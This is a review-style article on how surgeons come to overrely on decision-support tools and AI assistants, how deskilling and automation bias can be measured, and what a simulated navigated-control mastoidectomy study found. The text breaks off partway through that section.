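# Overreliance on Decision-Support Tools in Surgery: How Surgeons Judge and Perform With and Without Assistance

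## What do assistants do for surgeons, and what can go wrong when surgeons rely on them?

Decision-support tools in surgery are devices and programs that inform, advise or physically restrain a surgeon. Some show where the tip of an instrument lies inside the patient. Others mark anatomy on the video or estimate the chance of a complication, and a few stop a drill before it reaches a nerve. *Assistant* means any of these tools, including language models that answer a surgeon's questions. *Unassisted practice* means doing the same task with the assistant absent or switched off.

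The case for decision-support tools is strong in medicine at large. In a review of complacency risks in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both clinicians' care and patients' outcomes. The worry about overreliance is older than surgical AI. Psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits argued that people who work with a good automatic system tend to check it too little, and that they lose the skills they would need if it failed. A surgeon could likewise believe a display that is wrong during an operation, or struggle to operate without it when it is down.

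### What assistants take over

The usual way to classify automation comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a person's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each function to a different degree, so one device may do nearly all of the gathering and none of the choosing.

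Pointer navigation gathers information by showing the surgeon where a hand-held pointer is on a scan taken before the operation. A camera tracks markers on the pointer and on the patient's head, and software matches the head to the scan. When the surgeon touches a spot with the pointer, a crosshair appears at that spot on the scan. The surgeon still has to work out what the tissue is and what to do about it. The weak point is the match between the head and the scan. If a marker has slipped, the crosshair may be a few millimetres off even though the screen looks normal.

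AI that recognizes anatomy gives the surgeon an interpretation of the tissue as well as a picture. In keyhole removal of the gallbladder, programs can now mark safe and dangerous zones for dissection on the live video, according to *The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026), a commentary based on a lecture to American gastrointestinal surgeons.

A preoperative risk calculator helps surgeons choose whether to operate. It takes the patient's age, illnesses and planned procedure and returns a percentage risk of death or of particular complications. Strictly, the percentage is still analysis, but it becomes part of the choice once a surgeon operates below some figure and declines above it. O’Keeffe also describes models that use preoperative data to predict how difficult a gallbladder removal will be, which a surgeon could use to decide who should operate.

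Navigated control adds an automatic stop to navigation. The plan marks the border of a protected structure, such as the facial nerve, on the scan. While the surgeon drills, the system tracks the drill and stops its motor when the tip reaches that border.

*Automation in surgery* (Manzey, Strauss and colleagues, 2009) adapts this kind of scheme to the operating room. It merges gathering and analysis into one function, keeps decision-making and execution, and asks whether the surgeon or the machine is active or passive in each. This gives six categories, each with a different degree of automation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), an editorial with no data on surgeons, draws a contrast that is simpler for everyday use: a navigation system can show a surgeon where an implant is, while an AI system may propose where it should be. The contrast matters because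 a surgeon can compare a reported position with an existing plan, but has to make a second plan to check one that the system proposes.

### A gallbladder removal with the wrong duct coloured

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. It empties through the cystic duct into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, surgeons clip and cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it. The classic serious error in this operation is cutting the common bile duct by mistake. The standard precaution is to obtain the *critical view of safety* before cutting either structure. The surgeon clears away fat and scar tissue and frees the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, until only two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder.

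An assistant might tint the cystic duct green on the surgeon's screen. If the gallbladder is badly inflamed and scarring has pulled the cystic duct into line with the common bile duct, the software could tint the common bile duct green by mistake.

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little because the user expects it to work. For example, a surgeon who has seen the tint mark the right place in a hundred operations glances at it and stops dissecting before the critical view is complete, missing available evidence that the tint is wrong.

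*Automation bias* is giving the system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a surgeon checks a duct that the system has tinted green to mark it as the cystic duct. The duct is wider than a cystic duct should be and continues behind the gut. Both observations suggest that the label is wrong, but the surgeon attributes them to swelling and unusual anatomy and accepts the label.

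Either surgeon may then clip and cut the green duct. This is a *commission error*, a wrong action taken because the assistant advised it. An *omission error* is missing something because the assistant did not flag it. For example, the same patient might have a small extra duct running from the liver close to the gallbladder. If the software does not tint it, a surgeon who would otherwise have dissected that tissue slowly might burn across the duct.

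Researchers often discuss automation bias and complacency together. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined what people do when automation first fails after a long run of correct performance. They treat incorrect advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. This division is useful but imprecise, since a surgeon can also follow incorrect advice out of complacency, cutting a duct wrongly marked green simply because they didn't look.

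*Overreliance* means relying on an assistant when one's own judgement would have done better, so it always involves a comparison with an operation that did not take place. If this surgeon would have recognised the common bile duct without the tint, the surgeon cut it because of overreliance. If the scarring would have fooled the surgeon anyway, the assistant failed to help, but the surgeon did not overrely on it. Heavy use of a tool does not prove overreliance, because it is sensible to follow a tint that is right more often than one's own eye, at least until there is some sign that it is wrong in the current operation.

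Surgeons can also rely on a tool too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used *misuse* for overreliance, which they said leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, and *disuse* for the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which become common when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning fires in 95% of operations where the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct and in 5% of the others, and the danger arises in 5 of 1,000 operations. The warning will fire about 55 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. A surgeon who learns from the false alarms to ignore the warning will also ignore it when the danger is real.

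The two remaining terms describe changes in a surgeon's skill over a longer period than this one operation. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability the operator once had, and it shows when the operator works unassisted. If the tint is off one day, a surgeon who could tell the ducts apart five years ago now hesitates or gets them wrong. The best-known report of such a decline concerns Polish endoscopists, who are not surgeons. *Failure to acquire skill* is never developing the ability because an assistant supplied it during training. A young surgeon who learned the operation with green ducts may do just as badly without the tint, but has not declined. Vaishya and Vaish describe such a trainee as someone who becomes very good at verifying answers without ever learning to generate one.

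The surgeon who cut the duct may have been able to spot the error but did not look, or looked and trusted the colour over a sound observation. Or the surgeon may have looked hard and no longer been able to tell. The patient's injury is identical in each case, but the remedies have little in common, since reminders to check don't help a surgeon who cannot see what is wrong. Writers on the subject often conflate misplaced trust with lost skill. O'Keeffe, for example, defines automation complacency as a progressive degradation of manual skill and situation awareness (knowing what is around the instrument, what it means and what will happen next), which makes lost skill part of the definition of misplaced trust. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a single bad outcome, and only some study designs allow them to.

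### Why people check reliable systems less

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators of industrial plants, but it anticipated most of the later debate. Designers automate a process because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this job was close to impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Having them log the readings does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

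Unlike these plant operators, who sit and watch, a surgeon with a tinted duct on the screen is also cutting, retracting, talking to the anaesthetist and controlling a small bleed, so boredom is rarely the problem. The later account by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, fits surgery better. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together and found that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A person with several tasks takes attention from the one that seems to need it least. On this view, a surgeon becomes complacent about the tinted duct because they are busy with the bleed.

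Then there is what checking brings in. Let *p* be the chance that the tint is wrong in a given operation, *q* the chance that a careful check would reveal the error, *L* the harm that the check would then prevent, and *c* the cost of checking in time and attention. Checking is worth it whenever

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that *p* is 1 in 500, *q* is 0.8, and a surgeon would gladly spend 500 extra hours operating to avoid one bile duct injury. The check is then worth 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, per operation, so it is well worth making if it takes two minutes. But in 499 operations out of 500 there is no error to find, and a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year will wait five years, on average, for the first one. Almost every check therefore takes time without any benefit the surgeon can see. Janhonen and colleagues point to the general human habit of saving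 mental effort and call the result partly "learned carelessness", which affects experts no less than amateurs. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it feels. If a tint is wrong in 3% of operations, a surgeon still has about a one in twenty chance of seeing 100 correct ones in a row. Those successes may also come mostly from easy cases. O'Keeffe describes a series of planned gallbladder removals in which an AI system agreed with blinded experts on the critical view in every case. But nearly all such evidence comes from single hospitals and mostly uninflamed gallbladders. Most bile duct injuries occur during operations on inflamed and scarred gallbladders, where developers have tested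 the programs least. A surgeon could become justifiably confident in a program over a year of easy cases, then trust it just as much in the first hard one, where that confidence is no longer justified.

Bainbridge was equally pessimistic about what automation does to operators' skills. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of strength and timing, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. How well people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it, and they develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. More than forty years ago, she also described failure to acquire skill, reporting a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. When an operator has to take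 over, something has already gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

How much of this applies to surgery depends on which function the assistant has taken over. A surgeon who follows a tint still does all the dissecting, so there is little reason to expect their dissection to get worse. They may, however, get worse at recognising the duct. If they do, *q* falls in the inequality above, and checking becomes less useful as the surgeon comes to need the tint more. Misplaced trust and lost skill could therefore make each other worse. This argument is theoretical, and Bainbridge's evidence came from process control and flight decks.

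### How common AI is in operating rooms

Surgeons appear to rarely use AI during operations as of 2026. The best recent figure comes from a survey of 53 surgeons in 19 countries, from residents to consultants, reported in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, *Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026). Of these surgeons, 42 (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during surgery, five used one rarely, five sometimes and one often. The share who had never used one varied little with experience, from 76% to 82% across novices, intermediates and experts.

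The sample is small and unusual. Recruitment began at a hands-on course in Utrecht on keyhole surgery of the stomach and gullet, which the paper dates to March 2026, and participants then passed the survey on to their teams. People who attend such courses probably like new technology, so use may be even lower among surgeons in general. The researchers concede that some respondents may also have read "AI tools" broadly, which would also inflate the figure for use. Even with a random sample of 53, the share of surgeons who have never used AI tools could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly nine in ten. The figure doesn't cover older assistants that need no AI, such as navigation, which has been around long enough for German researchers to have surveyed its users.

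Three quarters of the survey's respondents (40 of 53) said they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery, though most had never used one. Of five functions, they rated anatomy recognition the most useful, at 4.57 out of 5, and guidance on decisions near the bottom, at 3.51. When asked who would benefit most, 91% chose trainees and fellows and 70% chose consultants (they could choose several groups). But trainees are still learning, so an assistant could stop them from developing a skill. Vaishya and Vaish cite a 2026 survey in which orthopaedic surgeons and trainees named overreliance and weakened independent judgement among the less experienced as a leading concern.

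Surgeons differ in how much they want AI guidance. In a 2025 survey, *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, 55 surgeons ranked four possible additions to surgical robots by preference. AI guidance came first for 20 and last for 17. The survey did not measure how surgeons use such tools.

O'Keeffe adds that no regulator has cleared an AI system to judge autonomously whether an operation is safe to continue. So few surgeons use AI while operating that few can have lost much skill by relying on it yet, or made a mistake by following it. Direct evidence on surgeons is therefore thin, and much of the research on both problems comes from endoscopists, radiologists and pathologists, who started working with AI earlier.

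## How can a study tell lost skill from misplaced trust?

Lost skill and misplaced trust can cause the same error, such as a cut duct, so researchers have to test surgeons under conditions where the two produce different results. Lost skill should show up when the assistant is off, and misplaced trust when it is on but wrong. The hard part is keeping everything else equal between those conditions.

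### Four scores and how to compare them

Take a test in which surgeons watch short clips of gallbladder removals and say whether the structure about to be clipped is the cystic duct. Researchers need four scores:

- the unassisted score before the surgeons start using an assistant
- the unassisted score after they have used it for some time
- the assisted score on clips where the advice is right
- the assisted score on clips where the advice is wrong

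The benefit of right advice is how much it raises surgeons' scores above their unassisted scores on the same clips. Overreliance is how much wrong advice lowers their scores below that baseline. Deskilling is the fall in the unassisted score between the two dates, minus any fall over the same period among surgeons who never had the assistant. Without that comparison group, researchers could mistake a harder second set of clips for lost skill.

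In an invented example, surgeons get 80% of clips right without assistance, 92% with correct advice and 60% with incorrect advice. The advice is correct on 90% of clips, so their average with the assistant is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%. A researcher who compared only the averages would report a gain of 8.8 points and miss the 20-point loss on the 10% of clips where the advice is incorrect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers test whether people with AI outperform people alone but don't measure overreliance.

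The same figures show how reliable the assistant has to be before it is worth switching on. If *R* is the share of clips on which the advice is right, surgeons break even when

92*R* + 60(1 − *R*) = 80,

which gives *R* = 62.5%. Below that they would do better with the assistant off. For automation in general, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, cite reviews that put the crossover at about 70%, at least under high workload. They add that some people kept relying on systems so inaccurate that they would have done better with none. Both figures treat all errors as equally bad, which a surgeon would not.

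The 20-point loss also depends on the assumption that surgeons would have scored 80% unassisted on the clips the assistant gets wrong. Software tends to fail on scarred or unusual anatomy, where surgeons struggle too. If they would have scored only 65% unassisted on those clips, overreliance accounts for 5 points of the loss and the difficulty of the clips for the other 15.

When researchers measure the unassisted score matters just as much. Suppose they run the wrong-advice test after a year of use, when the unassisted score has fallen from 80% to 70%. If they compare the 60% score with wrong advice to the old 80%, they will attribute the whole gap to overreliance. But half of that gap comes from the drop in unassisted performance, not from following bad advice. Trainees have no earlier score to compare with, so researchers need a second group who trained without the assistant.

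Endoscopists, who are not surgeons, have taken a test much like this one. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 clips, each of one growth in the bowel, and asked whether it was an adenoma. The endoscopists first diagnosed the growths alone, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Their overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Compared with diagnosing alone, their odds of being correct were multiplied by 3.48 when the AI was right and by 0.54 when it was wrong. An endoscopist with an 80% chance of diagnosing a growth correctly alone would therefore have about a 93% chance with right advice and a 68% chance with wrong advice.

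So the overall gain of three points combined a large benefit with considerable overreliance. But all the endoscopists did the unassisted session first, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also did no further session without the AI afterward, so the experiment did not test for deskilling.

### Why a worse unassisted score need not mean lost skill

Macnamara and colleagues argue for testing people without the assistant because removing it ends automation bias and complacency but does not restore a lost skill. This is surely right about following bad advice, since there is no longer any advice to follow. It is less convincing about habits. A surgeon who has spent a year waiting for the tint to appear may still look less carefully for the first few cases without it. Some surgeons may not try very hard in a test when they know they will have the assistant again the next day. Others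 may have come to expect dangerous cases to be rare, or may lose concentration after an hour of clips. Any of these would lower the unassisted score of someone who can still tell the ducts apart.

Signal detection theory helps with part of this problem. It describes a yes-or-no judgement with two numbers: *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, and *criterion*, the readiness to report one. In the clip test, the target is a common bile duct about to be clipped. The hit rate *H* is the share of dangerous clips that the surgeon reports as dangerous. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of safe clips that the surgeon also reports as dangerous. Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) are then

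*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A higher *d′* means that the surgeon separates dangerous from safe clips better. A positive *c* means that the surgeon is reluctant to report danger, and a negative *c* that the surgeon reports it readily.

Here are two ways in which a surgeon's hit rate could fall from 80% to 70%:

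| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the assistant | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Afterwards, more reluctant to report danger | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| Afterwards, less able to see it | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |

The reluctant surgeon misses more dangerous clips but raises fewer false alarms, and tells the ducts apart as well as ever. The less able surgeon misses more dangerous clips and also raises more false alarms. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the same reasoning to family doctors deciding whether a patient might have cancer. A doctor who raises the criterion for referral refers fewer patients who need it and fewer who don't.

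A shift in criterion is consistent with misplaced trust but doesn't prove it. A surgeon who has got used to leaving warnings to the software might well wait for stronger evidence before speaking up, but so might one who has just heard that most of the clips are safe, or whom a colleague has scolded for a false alarm. Similarly, a fall in sensitivity (*d′*) doesn't prove lost skill, because a surgeon who isn't paying attention is also worse at telling safe clips from unsafe ones.

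The calculation breaks down when people hardly ever raise a false alarm. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about vigilance experiments, where people watch for rare events. Lost sensitivity should push false alarms up, and a more cautious criterion should push them down. If false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, and researchers can't tell the two causes apart. Suppose a surgeon reports 16 of 20 dangerous clips before using the assistant and 14 of 20 afterwards, with no false alarms on 20 safe clips either time. Since *z*(0) is infinite, researchers have to adjust the rates, usually by adding half a case to the count and one to the total. The data can't show whether the surgeon lost skill or became more cautious, even though the adjusted *d′* falls from 2.77 to 2.48 and *c* rises from 0.59 to 0.74, as if both had happened. Researchers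 can address this by including safe clips that look dangerous, so that even good surgeons get some of them wrong. Clinical records often contain no false-alarm rate. The Polish colonoscopy study, for instance, reported adenoma detection rates.

Even with good data, *d′* for one person is imprecise. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026) reports *d′* for six examiners, three of them ear, nose and throat specialists, who judged from ultrasound images whether up to 149 salivary gland lumps were malignant. The values ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the lowest had a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.34, which is wider than the fall from 1.68 to 1.05 in the table above. The examiner with the highest *d′* had six years of experience, while two with about twenty years scored 1.64 and 1.61. Researchers who match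 exposed and unexposed surgeons on years in practice therefore can't assume that the two groups started out equally skilled. Pillong and colleagues also warn that *c* may vary with the mix of cases, the instructions and the clinical context, so these should be the same in tests before and after exposure.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

A study needs to test how surgeons use an assistant, not just ask how much they trust it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. One reason is that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so even measures better than these ratings have mostly been tested on people with no professional stake in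 the answer.

Where the answer is a number, such as a complication risk, the usual measure is *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). A surgeon who first puts the risk at 10%, sees a calculator give 30% and settles on 20% has a weight of advice of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, cites research in which the average weight was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk in which it was about 0.54.

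The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice. If the two are close, small changes can produce large values. For example, a surgeon who goes from 29% to 32% after advice of 30% scores 3. Many researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Another version of the formula uses absolute differences and always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether people moved toward the advice or away from it. If the surgeon who started at 10% reacts against the calculator's 30% and drops to 5%, that version gives 0.17, as though the surgeon had followed the advice a little. No version of the formula measures whether the advice was good.

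For yes-or-no answers, the most direct measure of harm is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right. A person who was right at first can keep the correct answer or drop it, and a person who was wrong can take the AI's correct answer or keep their own wrong one. Separate rates for these two situations show how well people resist bad advice and how well they use good advice.

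Suppose the surgeons in the invented example judge 1,000 clips and only change their answers towards the advice. The advice is wrong on 100 clips. The surgeons' first answer is right on 80 of these, but they abandon 20 of those correct answers, so the overturning rate is 25%. On the 900 clips where the advice is right, they start with 180 mistakes and correct 108 of them, or 60%.

Other ways of counting give very different impressions of the same behaviour. The surgeons changed their answer on 12.8% of clips, which counts good and bad changes together. They ended up agreeing with wrong advice on 40 of the 100 clips where it was given, which many researchers would call a 40% overreliance rate, but on 20 of those 40 they had been wrong from the start. They gave up a correct answer on the other 20, which is 2% of all 1,000 clips. Rosbach and colleagues also divide by all AI-assisted estimates,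 so their figure of about 7% is not the chance that a pathologist gives up a correct answer on seeing a wrong one.

When people answer a second time two weeks after the first, some will change their minds even if they get no advice. To measure this noise, researchers need a group that judges the same cases twice without advice.

Overturned answers don't show whether people follow an assistant too often overall. In the invented example, the assistant alone is right on 90% of clips, and the surgeons using it are right on 88.8%. The surgeons would have done slightly better by always following it, even though they lost 20 points by following it when it was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat this kind of conflict as a flaw in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They define reliance only over cases where the person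 and the AI disagree, because agreement doesn't show whether the person followed the AI. They then split the loss into a part that comes from following the advice too often or too seldom and a part that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The surgeons in the example disagree with the assistant on 260 clips but follow its advice on 128 of them. If the assistant had been right on all 128, they would have scored 92.8%. Their main problem is failing to recognise bad advice, and a general warning to trust the assistant less could easily lower their score.

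### Testing for overreliance

In a crossover, each surgeon does the task both with and without the assistant, and half of them start with it. This is a good way to measure benefit because comparing surgeons with themselves cancels out differences in talent. It can also measure overreliance if the researchers report right-advice and wrong-advice cases separately. But the comparison is less reliable if the first half affects the second. Reverberi and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues both left at least two weeks between sessions so that people would forget the cases, although in both experiments everyone worked unassisted first. Surgeons can forget a case and still remember what they learned from it, so one who has picked up some anatomy from the tint will take it into the unassisted half. Researchers studying deskilling look for this kind of lasting effect, but in a crossover it interferes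 with the comparison.

A wrong-advice trial is a test case in which researchers deliberately make the assistant err. If they randomly assign clips to get right advice, wrong advice or none, the wrong advice won't be concentrated in the hard cases, as it is when software errs on its own. The surgeon's skill is the same from one clip to the next, so a worse score with wrong advice than with none must come from the advice. The main difficulty is choosing how often the assistant should fail. If it is right 90% of the time, researchers need 200 assisted clips per surgeon to get 20 with wrong advice. Making it fail more often saves time, but surgeons will soon notice and trust it less than they would trust the real product. The errors also have to be believable. Because misleading a surgeon during a real operation would be unethical, the trials have to use simulators or recordings.

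Surgeons who have noticed a tool make an error will watch it more closely, so complacency may be greatest just before the first failure. To measure it, researchers let the tool perform well for a long time and then introduce one error without warning. A second group must judge the same case without the tool, to show how many surgeons would have got it wrong anyway. Because each surgeon gives only one answer, the estimate is imprecise. If 10 of 20 surgeons miss the error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

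Most experiments on AI advice ask people to answer first and then show them the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and researchers can't calculate an overturning rate or a weight of advice without a first answer. But asking for one changes behaviour. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, including having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. An answer-first experiment may therefore understate how much surgeons overrely on a tint shown on the screen from the start.

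Researchers can also tell surgeons that a warning system is running when it is actually disabled, and compare their performance with clips on which they know it is off. No advice appears in either condition, and the surgeons' skill is the same in both, so any difference comes from what they believe. If they get 80% right when they know the system is off and 72% when they think it is on, the 8-point drop is due to complacency. This method only works for assistants that are normally silent, such as alarms, because surgeons would notice if a navigation display went blank. It also relies on deception, and surgeons may guess that the system is off after a few dangerous clips without a warning.

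### Testing for deskilling

The most direct test of deskilling is to randomly assign surgeons to work with or without a decision-support tool for some months, then test both groups unassisted. Macnamara and colleagues describe a version for learners. They expect learners with a good AI assistant to improve quickly and outperform the others at first, but possibly to do worse once the AI is removed. If so, their high scores during training would have hidden how little they could do alone. Experiments on navigated control have tested trainees in this way.

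Randomisation accounts for the differences between surgeons who choose to use an assistant and those who don't. A test before exposure is still useful because it shows whether the assisted group got worse or just improved less than the unassisted group. A trial lasting a few weeks may be too short for experienced surgeons to lose any skill. In a longer trial, surgeons in the unassisted group may start using another assistant. Surgeons who have worked with a tint for months will also find the plain picture unfamiliar, which could lower their scores for a while without any loss of skill.

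Researchers also have to test the right skill. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study by Casner and colleagues of airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with a high degree of automation. Their manual control and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering the next step and dealing with instrument failures. A test of manual control alone would have missed most of this decline, and a test of how neatly surgeons dissect could similarly miss a decline in recognising ducts. Surgeons' own opinions are not a good substitute for testing, because those who keep operating successfully with an assistant have little reason to notice that they are losing a skill.

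When surgeons do perform worse without the assistant, how quickly they recover can help show why. If they were only expecting help, their scores should recover within a few clips once they are told that none is coming and asked to take care. If they can no longer recognise the duct, they will need practice and feedback. So it makes sense to retest them with a reminder and no feedback before retraining them. Surgeons who never had the assistant should take the same retests, since everyone improves with practice. Quick recovery doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, because people usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. It also wouldn't make the loss harmless, since the first few patients would still have had a surgeon who was out of practice.

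### Why the number of surgeons matters more than the number of cases

A study of 20 surgeons who each do 50 cases has 1,000 cases, but it doesn't have 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A good surgeon does well in most cases and a poor one does badly in many, so each extra case from the same surgeon adds less than a case from a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intracluster correlation*, *r*, which is the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between surgeons. When researchers randomise surgeons, so that all of a surgeon's cases fall in the same group, they have to divide the number of cases by the *design effect*,

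1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of cases per surgeon. With 50 cases each and *r* = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and the 1,000 cases are worth about 290.

If surgeons score 80% unassisted, a study with two groups of 10 surgeons, each doing 50 cases, could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points. If all 1,000 cases were independent, it could detect a difference of about 7 or 8 points. Doubling the cases to 100 per surgeon raises the effective number of independent cases only to about 336, and adding more cases for the same 20 surgeons could never raise it above 400. Dividing the original 1,000 cases among 40 surgeons, with 25 each, would raise it to about 455.

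An *r* of 0.05 is a reasonable guess for surgery, though it depends on the outcome. *Clustering in surgical trials* (Cook, Bruckner and colleagues, 2012) estimated *r* from 10 trials. The median among surgeons was 0.072 for surgical complications and 0.394 for operating time, though most of the individual estimates were very uncertain. At 0.394, the 1,000 cases would give only as much information as fewer than 50 independent cases, so a study that used speed as its measure of skill would need many more surgeons. *Improvement in staff behavior during surgical procedures to prevent post-operative complications (ARIBO2)*, the protocol of a trial in orthopaedic surgery, reports that detecting a difference between complication rates of 7% and 10% would have required 2,706 patients if they were randomised individually. Because the trial randomised whole centres, and assumed an *r* of 0.05 and about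 54 patients per surgeon, it needed 9,945 patients and 183 surgeons.

In a crossover study, each surgeon works both with and without the assistant, so differences between surgeons cancel out. Cook and colleagues give a design effect of 1 − *r* for continuous outcomes, which slightly reduces the number of cases needed. This makes benefit and overreliance fairly easy to study, although surgeons may react differently to an assistant, and a handful of them can't represent the rest. Deskilling is harder to study because nobody can spend the same year both with and without an assistant. Researchers have to compare different surgeons, and testing everyone beforehand removes only the differences present at the start. Surgeons will also change by different amounts over the year, and researchers can average that out only by recruiting more of them.

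## How do assisted and unassisted surgeons compare when the assistant works?

### Drilling behind the ear with an automatic stop

Manzey and colleagues had the same people operate with and without navigated control, the system that stops a drill at the border of a protected structure. The operation was a simulated mastoidectomy, in which a surgeon drills out as much infected bone as possible from the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. The facial nerve, the membrane around the brain and the sigmoid sinus (a large vein that drains the brain) are all nearby. The automatic stop protects against drilling too far, which may injure one of these structures, but not against drilling too little, which leaves infected bone behind.

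Seventeen medical students near the end of their studies or doctors who had just finished took part. The results cover 14 of them, because the researchers excluded three for technical problems or for taking more than three hours. None had done a mastoidectomy before. Each practised twice on an artificial skull without the assistant, then operated once with it and once without it, on different days. Half started with the assistant. Sensors in the skull recorded injuries. The vein lay further out in the test skulls than in the practice skulls, which made it easier to hit.

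| | With navigated control | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Operating time | 100 min | 64 min |
| Expert's rating of quality (five-point scale) | 2.36 | 2.57 |
| Expert's rating of complication risk (1 to 4) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Workload reported by participants (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Reaction time to a tone | 1,151 ms | 1,039 ms |
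| Questions on the skull's anatomy answered correctly (of 3) | 1.0 | 1.64 |

All three injuries were to the vein. The researchers reported no statistical test for them, and the numbers are too small to prove much on their own. Only three participants had different results in their two operations, and chance alone would make all three differ in the same direction one time in four. But a drill that switches off at the border can hardly cross it if the tracking is accurate, so the system plausibly prevents such injuries. For the same reason, the absence of injuries with the system is mostly evidence about the tracking and the plan, since even a participant who had forgotten about the vein would have finished without injuring it.

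### More infected bone left behind

Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, compared bones that 14 participants drilled in assisted and unassisted operations. An expert who did not know which bones came from assisted operations found no significant difference in quality, but laser measurements showed a significant difference. These measurements compared the participants' bones with the best one in the sample, which an experienced ear, nose and throat surgeon had picked. On average, participants removed 464 mm³ too much bone with the assistant and 1,793 mm³ without it. They also left behind 688 mm³ of infected bone with the assistant and 449 mm³ without it, so the assistant increased that error by about half.

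Luz and colleagues suspect that the participants misread false stops. The motor stopped whenever the tracking camera lost sight of the drill, just as it did at the border, so some participants may have thought they had reached the border and given up on that spot too early. If they would have carried on drilling correctly without the assistant, this was overreliance, even though the system's main function worked well. The laser measurements can't confirm this explanation, because they show where the drilling ended but not why.

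Luz and colleagues favour the assistant on balance, because it reduced excess drilling by 1,329 mm³ and increased the infected bone left behind by only 239 mm³. That comparison isn't convincing, because drilling into a vein and leaving an infection to return are different harms that can't be weighed by volume alone. The reference bone also came from an assisted operation, so it probably resembled the other assisted bones, which were limited by the same border. It seems to be included in the assisted averages as a perfect result. Without it, those averages would be about 500 mm³ of excess bone removed and 741 mm³ of infected bone left behind.

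### Why false stops confuse the workload results

Participants found the operation more demanding with the assistant and, above all, more frustrating. While drilling, they also pressed a pedal whenever they heard a tone, about every 90 seconds. They took 629 milliseconds to react when they had nothing else to do, and over a second during the operation. They were slowest with the assistant, which suggests it left them less attention to spare.

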